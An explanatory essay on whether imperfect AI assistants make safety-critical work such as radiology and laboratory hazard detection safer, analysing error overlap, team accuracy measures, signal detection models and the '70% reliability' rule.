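# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical work: when an imperfect AI assistant improves overall safety

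## What it means for an imperfect assistant to make work safer

Human-AI teaming means that a person and an AI system work on the same task, usually with the person making the final decision. In medicine, driving and aviation, the AI is often a checker, such as software that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray or warns a driver that the car is leaving its lane. These assistants make mistakes, sometimes many, and so do the people who use them. An imperfect assistant makes work safer if the person and the AI together make fewer harmful errors than the arrangement they replace.

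Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show disease. A radiologist (a doctor who reads medical images) finds 8 of the 10, and an AI reading the same scans finds 7. If someone acts on every true finding from either one, the total they find together depends on which cases each finds, as well as how many. If the AI's 7 are all among the radiologist's 8, the total stays at 8. If they include both of the scans that the radiologist missed, the total is 10. If the two make their mistakes independently, the expected total is 9.4, because they would both miss an average of 6% of the diseased scans (20% × 30%). An AI that found only 2 of the 10 could also bring the total to 10, if those were the 2 that the radiologist missed.

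In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this point to criticise a common way of testing AI, and specifically LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. By Radpour's account, its creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that a tool catching two out of three hazards is useless only if the human operator catches none.

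That seems right, but the reply only works if the AI catches hazards that people miss and people then act on its warnings. Radpour mostly assumes the first condition, on the grounds that software doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. But some hazards are hard for anyone to detect, and software may miss a faint tumour for the same reason people do. So an assistant's score, whether 70% or 95%, doesn't show whether it makes work safer.

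### Counting the errors

A miss is a hazard or disease that goes undetected, and a false alarm is a warning about one that isn't there. The radiologist in the example has 2 misses and the AI has 3, but the 990 healthy scans matter too. Suppose the radiologist wrongly flags 40 of them and the AI wrongly flags 90. Suppose also that when they work together, the radiologist reads every scan before seeing the AI's flags, then changes her mind about 16 scans. One is a diseased scan she had missed, and the other 15 are healthy scans she had rightly cleared.

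| | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Radiologist with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased scans found (of 10) | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Misses | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| False alarms (of 990 healthy scans) | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Share of all scans ending in error | 4.2% | 9.3% | 5.6% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the standard measures here. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of image-reading software, defines sensitivity as the probability that a test is positive for patients who have the disease, and specificity as the probability that it is negative for patients who don't. The last row of the table gives the error rate of each arrangement. For the radiologist and the AI together, this is the system-level error rate, the share of cases that end in error after both have contributed.

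The pair misses half as many diseased scans as the radiologist alone, but its overall error rate is higher. The AI has removed one miss and added 15 false alarms, so it makes the work safer if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when a miss means a cancer is found late and a false alarm means an unnecessary second appointment, but harder to believe when a false alarm leads to surgery. Radpour treats false alarms as "operational friction" and misses as catastrophes, which may well be right for explosions in laboratories but is too hasty as a general rule.

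The overall error rate can also mislead because the base rate, the share of cases that really have the disease, is only 1% here. A program that called every scan healthy would miss every case of the disease, yet its error rate would be 1.0% (10 scans in 1,000), lower than any in the table.

Real base rates can be lower than the one in the example. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, give a typical rate of 0.5% for European programmes that screen women every two years. Halving the example's base rate to match, with the AI's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, reduces the share of its flags that are real from about 1 in 14 to about 1 in 27.

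Rare diseases also make a safety gain hard to measure. Sossavi and colleagues calculate that 10,000 screening examinations at that base rate contain about 50 cancers, and that the margin of error on the detection rate is about 0.14 percentage points either way. That margin equals about 14 cancers, so an assistant that found 5 extra ones could easily appear to have no effect. Researchers often get round this by adding more diseased scans to the test set. The FDA accepts such studies as a possible substitute for a trial in the clinic, but warns that the added scans will probably change how the readers perform.

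### Choosing the comparison

A person working with an AI can be compared with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two is better. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name two of the possible results: augmentation, when the person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy, when the person with AI does better than either one alone.

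Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the difference between augmentation, where people do better with an AI than alone, and synergy, where the combination also does better than the AI alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI, which is a large augmentation. But the AI alone scored 73%, so there was no synergy, and people made the AI's answers worse. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone again scored 73%, and the combination reached 90%, which is synergy. On average, the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled in *AutoAnalysis* showed augmentation without synergy, as in the hotel reviews.

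Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the two definitions as probabilities. Let X be the truth about a case, H the person's own judgement, A the AI's output and F the final decision. Then:

- augmentation: Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)
- synergy: the same, and also Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)

Suppose that the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree. The AI can then change the outcome only when they disagree. Augmentation occurs when the AI's correct advice fixes the person's mistakes more often than its wrong advice leads her to abandon a correct judgment. Synergy also requires her to overrule the AI correctly more often than she overrules it wrongly.

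The AI corrected 1 of the radiologist's readings and turned 15 correct ones into errors. The pair is right on 94.4% of scans and the radiologist alone on 95.8%, so there is no augmentation on overall accuracy. Yet the pair has higher sensitivity than either the radiologist or the AI alone. A claim of augmentation or synergy therefore means little without a stated measure, and a measure of safety has to give more weight to the errors that do more harm.

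A safety decision usually depends on what the new arrangement would replace. A hospital considering the software has to choose between its current way of reading scans and reading them with the software. If one radiologist reads each scan today, the right comparison is with that radiologist working alone, so the relevant result is augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this for settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, even though they are mainly interested in synergy.

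Regulators take a similar view. The FDA says that the most relevant comparison should generally be reading without the software, and US rules require makers of these image analysers to show that their product improves readers' performance. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum also asks for an assessment of the human-AI team in its intended setting "rather than just the device in isolation".

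However, the existing arrangement may already involve more than one person. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The FDA lists this practice, known as double reading, as another possible comparison for software that works as a second reader. In the earlier example, one radiologist finds 8 of the 10 diseased scans, so an AI that raises the total to 9 makes a hospital with one reader safer. If a second radiologist would also raise the total to 9, replacing that radiologist with the AI adds no safety, though it may save a lot of time. If the second radiologist would have found all 10, the replacement leaves one more patient undiagnosed.

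The AI alone becomes a relevant comparison once it is a real option, which means that the law allows it and somebody is prepared to run it that way. There are signs that this is more than a theoretical worry. In *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one study's readers improved with an AI's help from 83% to 86% sensitivity and from 77% to 79% specificity. The same AI on its own outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It is fair to ask what some of those radiologists would add to it. (The society also points out that AI's advantage over radiologists in test sets largely went away when researchers compared it with past readings from ordinary screening.)

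The *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at telling diseased images from healthy ones, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians.

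Something like this may already be legal for part of breast screening. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that a European certification of September 2026 allows software from the company Vara to report normal breast scans in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. This claim comes from a single report on a trade news site, so I treat it with some caution. If it is correct, screening services in those countries have a third choice for normal scans, which is to let the software report them alone. Showing that a radiologist does better with AI than without it would then no longer be enough to show that the team is the safest choice available.

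### The roles an assistant can have

How much an AI's mistakes matter depends on where in the work it is used. People's work changes too. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

The most cautious role for an AI is as a background checker. People do the work as they always did, and they see the AI's assessment only if it conflicts with their decision. The breast-screening study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) used an AI in this way. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, without seeing the AI's assessment. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious region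 marked. When the AI misses a cancer, the patient is no worse off than she would have been without it, provided that the first readers stay as careful as they were. Its false alarms take up the senior readers' time, and some may lead to unnecessary recalls.

A second reader has a larger role, and the term is used for two different set-ups. In the FDA's usage, a clinician reads the scan unaided, then reads it again with the software's marks displayed. The agency distinguishes this from concurrent reading, where the marks are available from the start and the clinician may never form an unaided opinion. In European breast screening, the AI can replace the second human reader. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) describes one version, in which the AI's reading counts as the second if it agrees with the first reader's, and a second person reads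 the scan if it doesn't. The weakness is that if the first reader and the AI both miss a cancer, nobody looks again, because the two readings agree.

In triage, the AI sorts cases before people read them. In some of the screening studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI acted as a gatekeeper, clearing the lowest-risk scans without a human reading. This removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the human workload. In the Swedish trial MASAI, at least one person read every scan, and the AI's score determined which scans had two readers. Human readers can't catch a gatekeeper's misses because they never see the scans it clears. If the AI in the example cleared every scan it didn't flag, the radiologist would never see 3 of the 10 diseased scans. The same 70% sensitivity might still be useful in a background checker.

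An adviser gives its opinion when asked. Two studies in the same review came close to this. The radiologist made every decision and could call up scores and heat maps (coloured overlays that show suspicious areas). But people consult an adviser when they feel unsure, and a radiologist who has overlooked a tumour may feel no doubt about that scan, so she has no reason to ask.

An automatic actor, such as a car's emergency braking system, acts without waiting for anyone's approval. In some of the screening studies, the software recalled the women with the highest scores by itself, and no reader could reverse the decision. False alarms from this kind of AI reach the patient or driver directly. Any person still involved supervises the machine and steps in when it goes wrong, which is quite different from doing the task.

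### How the gain can disappear

Whatever the assistant's role, its benefit can be lost in several ways. The person and the AI may miss the same problems, so that the AI mostly finds what the person would have found anyway. People may check less carefully because they know the AI is checking too. They may ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. Over time, they may also lose some of the skill they need to work without it or to notice when it is wrong.

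## The arithmetic of two imperfect checkers

Shared mistakes are the easiest of these problems to quantify. Radpour's defence of imperfect assistants depends on how rarely a person and an AI miss the same hazard, so this section examines the benchmark he criticises and then his own calculation.

### A score of 70% and the case against it

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios, such as students heating ethanol and toluene in open containers. To test hazard identification, it had models list the dangers in a scenario and scored them on how much of a reference list, prepared with human experts, they covered. In the ethanol scenario, GPT-4o warned about fire but left out burns and the harm from breathing the vapour. The best model scored 86.55%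 on the text-only multiple-choice questions, but the best score for identifying hazards was 67.85%.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models couldn't guarantee safe answers in a laboratory. Still, they advised researchers to prefer the best-scoring models, to use them "always under human oversight" and to verify their advice independently. That is close to the arrangement Radpour wants, so his complaint that they dismissed anything below 70% is a bit unfair. The figure looks more like a description of where the scores stopped than a pass mark. (The leading models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well score higher, but the dispute over what a score means doesn't depend on that.)

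Radpour builds his own argument on the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason developed to explain accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. An extra slice can therefore help even if it is full of holes, as long as they are in different places. Radpour adds an AI slice and calculates the joint miss rate, which is the share of real hazards that neither the person nor the AI catches:

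| Person catches | AI catches | Joint miss rate | Gain over the person alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 12 points |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 14 points |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 15% | 35 points |

The 6% in the middle row is the product of the two miss rates, as in the earlier radiologist example. Multiplying them is right only if the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard when the person has missed it. The table's figures also hold only if the person acts on every correct warning, even at the end of a night shift.

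Radpour acknowledges both conditions. He asks for benchmarks that measure error correlation (the degree to which the person and the AI fail on the same cases) and whether people follow the AI's prompts. But he mostly takes the first condition for granted.

The benchmark gives some reason for doubt. On average, the models covered about 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the dangers from improper operation. Trained researchers presumably also know the common hazards best. Radpour's main example of a hazard people overlook is the static electricity that caused a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs in India. But even the strongest models did worse on some topics, including electrical safety.

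The top score was also partly due to long answers. GPT-4o-mini came first by listing more hazards than the other models, and when Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. Radpour accepts long answers because even a clumsy suggestion can make a researcher stop and think. That is plausible for the first few suggestions, but someone also has to read the rest of the list.

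His clinical evidence shouldn't carry much weight. He cites a 2025 article by Liu and colleagues for the claim that AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12% in prospective cohort studies, which follow patients or clinicians forward in time. But *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes that article as a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 52 studies. The article reportedly found that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. The fall from 22% to 12% therefore remains unconfirmed. Even if it is correct, it shows only that clinicians did better with AI, which can happen whether or not their errors are independent of the AI's.

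### When both miss the same hazards

Let h be the person's miss rate when working alone and a be the AI's miss rate. The joint miss rate J is then:

J = h·a + ρ·√(h(1 − h)·a(1 − a))

The first term is Radpour's calculation. The second corrects it for the error correlation ρ, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the two checkers fail together more often than they would by chance. With h = 0.2 and a = 0.3, the square root is about 0.18, so each 0.1 of correlation adds about 1.8 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

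Suppose the person still misses 20% of all hazards, but misses 40% of the ones the AI misses. Together they then miss 30% × 40%, or 12%, of all hazards, double Radpour's figure. The person still catches 80% of hazards and the AI 70%, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Error correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of the person's misses that the AI catches |
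| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.33 | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 12% | 40% |
| 67% | 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

In the bottom row the AI adds nothing, because it misses every hazard the person misses. This can only happen if the AI misses at least as many hazards as the person. Radpour's tired researcher misses 50% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, so even with the worst possible overlap, the AI catches 20% of all hazards that the researcher would have missed. As he says, the case for an assistant is strongest where people perform badly, although a tired person also has to respond to the warnings.

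The top row shows a better case than independence. If the person and the AI never missed the same problem, they would miss nothing between them. Radpour describes their errors as "entirely distinct", but he gets his 6% by assuming that they overlap by chance.

The overlap between the AI's errors and the person's can matter more than the AI's score. An AI that catches 60% of hazards, with errors independent of the person's, leaves a joint miss rate of 8%. An AI that catches 70%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.33 with the person's, leaves 12%, so a laboratory that chose between them by benchmark score would pick the one that leaves more hazards undetected.

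### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

Two checkers do not necessarily fail independently, even if neither sees the other's work, as Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) showed in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They studied software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, and distinguished simple repetition, which helps because a random lapse is unlikely to happen twice, from diversity, which means that the second checker is good at the cases the first finds difficult.

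Suppose that 80% of hazards are easy to spot and 20% are hard. The person misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. The AI misses 20% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. For any given hazard, the person's chance of missing it doesn't depend on whether the AI misses it. Both miss 2% of the easy hazards and 42% of the hard ones, so the joint miss rate is 10%. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 6%.

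Strigini and colleagues write the joint miss rate as the product of the two overall miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance measures whether the same cases are difficult for both checkers, and here it is 4 percentage points. It can also be negative. If an AI missed 35% of the easy hazards and only 10% of the hard ones, it would still miss 30% overall, but the joint miss rate would fall to 4%.

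In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the same assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers wanted to protect critical systems by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, which relied on the programs rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from the same specification. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before they ran it on a million more.

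Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot one of the ways this can happen. Two of the affected programs failed 231 times and 37 times because of it. The first program also failed on all 37 of the tests that the second failed, so it couldn't have supplied the right answer on any of them. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

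Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. The original result covers one small program, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli later found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. Radpour's point that software doesn't get tired is an argument of this kind.

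A radiologist and an AI are surely less alike than two computer science students, so their errors may overlap less. The only way to find out how much less is to measure their errors on the same cases.

### Measured overlap in medicine

There is some evidence that people and AI look at medical images differently. In research reported by the AAU, an association of American universities, radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape, while neural networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the regions the radiologists thought important. But different methods can still fail on the same patient, because a faint tumour may have too little contrast for the radiologist and too little detail for the network.

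The results of the mammography studies are mixed. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024) tested whether two AI models could find cancers that both radiologists had missed in a double-reading programme. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe the result as a partly shared blind spot, because lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

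Other researchers have studied interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. In a study covered by HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence flags interval breast cancers visible at screening* (2025), the AI flagged cancers that were visible on the earlier scan more often than those that weren't. The visible ones include cancers that a reader could have caught, so the AI seems more useful against lapses of attention than against cancers that barely show on the scan. MDedge's *Artificial Intelligence Shows Promise in Detecting Missed Interval Breast Cancer* describes a study of 119 scans in which the AI found a substantial number of cancers that manual review had overlooked.

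The clearest estimate of the possible benefit comes from a study in which human readers detected some cancers only on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *AI finds cancer on mammography but falls short of double reading*, the AI did worse than double reading overall but found some of these cancers on the ordinary mammograms. The researchers estimated that AI could raise the detection rate from 6.4 to 7.7 cancers per 1,000 women in an "optimal scenario" in which readers act on every cancer the AI detects. That would be an increase of about a fifth from a checker that was worse than the people it was checking, which is Radpour's point.

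Studies that start with cancers radiologists missed can show that an AI catches some of them, but not whether its errors are independent of the radiologists' errors. Judging that also requires knowing what share of all cancers the AI finds. Suppose it finds 40% of the cancers radiologists missed. If it also finds 40% of all cancers, that is consistent with independent errors, but if it finds 80% of all cancers, its errors overlap heavily with the radiologists'.

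The evidence on diagnosis by language models is a little more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed. Adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy. Amoei and colleagues report that the study used 2,133 written cases. They also report that the models' errors were more like each other's than like people's, which suggests that a person would check a model's work better than a second model would. But written cases are more clear-cut than real patients, and the study combined separate answers, which is easier than getting a doctor to change her mind.

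*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports its largest improvement on diseases with an incidence below 0.001%, where the doctors had done worst on their own. One would hope for this result from a checker with different weaknesses, since a model's training data can include descriptions of diseases that a doctor will never see.

An AI can also lose its independence by seeing the person's answer first. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial that Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list contained all of them in only 3%. Radpour is right that stress doesn't give software tunnel vision, but software can apparently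 pick up tunnel vision from a clinician.

Amoei and colleagues want every hospital to measure how often its clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians would first diagnose a set of cases without help, the model would diagnose the same cases, and assessors would count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times as large as independence would produce. The correlation between the errors is only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number of shared ones.

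They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the level expected from independence. That seems too strict on its own. In their example, the model is right in 84% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, and a hospital that rejected it would lose the chance to correct those errors. The test is also hard to pass. By their calculation, even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000, because smaller samples leave the estimate too uncertain.

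This may help explain why good figures are scarce. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

### Adding the person's behaviour

The joint miss rate applies to a person who works as if the AI weren't there and then acts on every correct warning. Strigini and colleagues began with a similar model of mammogram reading but abandoned it because they couldn't assume that readers would search just as carefully with the software present, or judge a marked feature the same way as one they had noticed themselves.

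Their second model makes no such assumptions. It separates the hazards that the AI flags from those it doesn't, and asks how often the person fails on each. With simpler letters than theirs, the system's miss rate M is:

M = a·u + (1 − a)·f

Again, a is the AI's miss rate, u is the person's miss rate on hazards the AI doesn't flag, and f is the share of flagged hazards that are missed anyway. If a = 0.3, u = 0.2 and f = 0.05, then M = 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%. This is worse than Radpour's 6%, but less than half of the 20% the person would miss alone.

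The gain disappears when M reaches 20%. If f stays at 5%, this happens when u reaches 55%, meaning the person misses more than half of the hazards the AI doesn't flag. If u stays at 20%, it happens when f also reaches 20%, because the person then misses flagged hazards as often as she would without the AI.

Shared blind spots can account for much of a rise in u from 20% to 55%, even if no one changes their behaviour. The rest can come from people checking less carefully when the AI gives no warning. f is above zero because people dismiss some correct warnings, especially after many false ones.

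| Situation | u | f | System's miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, every correct warning acted on | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Independent errors, a few flagged hazards lost | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Correlation of 0.33, same careful checking | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Correlation of 0.33, less careful checking | 55% | 5% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.33, much less careful checking | 70% | 5% | 24.5% |

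The AI has the same 70% score in every row. In the last one, the person would do better without it.

Under the same formula, the gain in Radpour's night shift is smaller but still large. If the tired researcher loses a fifth of the flagged hazards, the miss rate falls from 50% to 29% instead of 15%. With u still at 50%, the gain would disappear if the researcher lost half of the flagged hazards.

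The formula also shows a limit to what a better AI can achieve. If the AI caught every hazard, a would be zero, but the system's miss rate would still be f. Strigini and colleagues call the difference between u and f an "importance index" because it measures how strongly the person's success depends on the AI's. When this difference is small, improving the AI barely reduces the system's miss rate.

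They illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for cancers on mammograms. For easy cancers, which make up 90% of the total, the reader misses 18% when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds. For difficult cancers, the figures are 90% and 40%. Together, the reader and software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth of its original value reduces this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%.

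A large difference between u and f can be misleading, however, because the difficult cancers may include some so faint that the software and the reader both miss them, and others that both usually find. The reader would then do much worse when the software failed, even if she ignored it. Teaching the software to mark the faint cancers would save fewer patients than the formula predicts, because she might look at the mark and still see nothing wrong.

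## How people combine their own judgement with the assistant's

The formulas in the previous section treat each opinion as a yes or a no. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow usually has some degree of suspicion instead, and whether an AI's flag changes her mind depends on how suspicious she already was. Signal detection theory, a standard psychological theory of how people detect faint signals, models both the degree of suspicion and the final decision.

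### Evidence and the criterion

According to signal detection theory, every case gives the observer some evidence that a hazard is present. Hazards produce more evidence on average than harmless cases, but the two overlap, so a harmless shadow on a scan can look worse than a tumour. The observer reports a hazard when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. If she lowers the criterion, she catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms.

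Her ability to tell hazards from harmless cases is a separate quantity, d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate d′ and the criterion c from the hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and the false alarm rate:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

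Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect. A positive c means the person demands strong evidence before saying yes.

In the example at the start, the radiologist working alone found 80% of diseased scans, with false alarms on 4.0% of healthy ones, for a d′ of 2.6. With the AI she found 90%, with false alarms on 5.6%, and her d′ rose to 2.9. She got better at telling the scans apart, but her overall error rate went up because her criterion also fell, from 0.45 to 0.16. When 99% of scans are healthy, a lower criterion adds many false alarms. With the same improvement in d′, she could have found about 87% of the diseased scans without any extra false alarms.

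### Ways of combining two opinions

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with several models of how a person might use an aid. Working alone, participants had a hit rate of about 82% and a false alarm rate of about 14%, or a d′ of 2. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time.

The best possible method is optimal weighting. The person and the aid each report how much evidence they have, and the team adds the two reports together, giving more weight to whichever has the higher d′. If their errors are independent, then:

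team d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²) = √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

Combining the two reports helps less when the person and the assistant share blind spots. If the random errors in the reports had a correlation of 0.33, the best possible d′ would be about 3.2. Getting the weights exactly right matters less, because weighting both reports equally still produces a d′ of 3.5 without that correlation.

Most warning systems only report yes or no. The best a person can do with such a system is use a contingent criterion, which means demanding less evidence after a warning and more without one. How much the person should adjust depends on how often the aid is right. In this experiment half the cases were signals, so a yes from the aid meant a 93% chance of a signal before the person looked. In the radiologist's example, 1% of scans show disease, so a flag raises the chance of disease only to about 7%, and the radiologist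 should still want to see something suspicious.

The other models are cruder. Under "best decides", whichever of the person and the aid has the higher d′ makes every decision. Under "coin flip", the person settles each disagreement at random. Under "probability matching", the person sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements because the aid is right 93% of the time. The team can also answer yes whenever either the person or the aid does, and Radpour's joint miss rate is based on this rule.

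| Strategy | Signals found | False alarms | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 82% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Coin flip | 88% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Probability matching | 93% | 7% | 2.9 |
| Aid alone, or best decides | 93% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Yes if either says yes | 99% | 20% | 3.1 |
| Contingent criterion, best settings | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Optimal weighting | 96% | 4% | 3.6 |

Optimal weighting has the highest d′, but saying yes if either does leaves the fewest misses. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the cruder rule could be safer than anything else in the table, provided that people can put up with a false alarm on a fifth of harmless cases. (A team using optimal weighting could do better still by lowering its criterion.)

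The contingent criterion also complicates the previous section's account of less careful checking. Missing many signals can be the right response to a good aid, even though it looks like negligence. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the best settings for this aid have the person dismiss only 1% of the signals it flags but miss 62% of those it doesn't, because only 7% of the cases without a warning are signals. If a miss did ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the best settings would have her miss only about 20% of the unflagged signals. Whether someone is checking too little therefore depends on the harm a miss would do, as well as on how good the aid is.

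### What people do with a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 adults in total, recruited from Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images where the split was only 52 to 48. The cover story was that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, whose answer appeared before the image. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether they had been correct.

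With the aid, participants' hit rate rose to about 90% on average and their false alarm rate fell to about 10%, a d′ of roughly 2.6. But they would have done better by copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley calculated each model's prediction for each participant and found that participants' d′ fell short of the "best decides" model by 0.29 and of the optimal weighting model by 1.00. Only the coin-flip model predicted worse performance than the participants achieved, and the probability matching model came closest to their results.

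People were not matching probabilities, because they agreed with the aid far less often than that strategy would produce. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. The other is that each person overrode the aid at some fixed rate, with the rates spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first, which seems right, since under the second, people would have no common tendency at all. The first is also more reassuring for safety, because it implies that people override the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong.

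In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low. They apparently ignored the number, because the improvement was no larger than in the experiment where the aid gave only its verdict. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

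*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an abstract on the same line of work, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people combined their own with an aid's.

Sorting dots is very different from reading scans, and these participants had no expertise to protect. But they knew exactly how reliable the aid was and got immediate feedback. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether she was right to overrule an AI, or never find out, so there is little reason to expect her to find the best criterion on her own.

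### The 70% rule

If people combine opinions badly, a poor enough aid could leave them worse off than no aid. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid must be for this to happen. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid from 20 earlier studies (16 by a later FAA review's count). They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, though a few scored +2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the percentage of cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

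This is a useful warning but a weak basis for a rule. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the FAA, repeated the analysis with stricter requirements. It dropped studies without a proper comparison, added three others and measured how large each effect was instead of whether it was significant. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the crossing point was 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

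The interval is so wide because results vary greatly between the individual studies. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations, a very large gain. In a flight experiment, the effects of aids that were right 60% of the time ranged from a loss of more than two standard deviations to a small gain. Only 2 of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and measured a secondary task that people did while operating an aircraft. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

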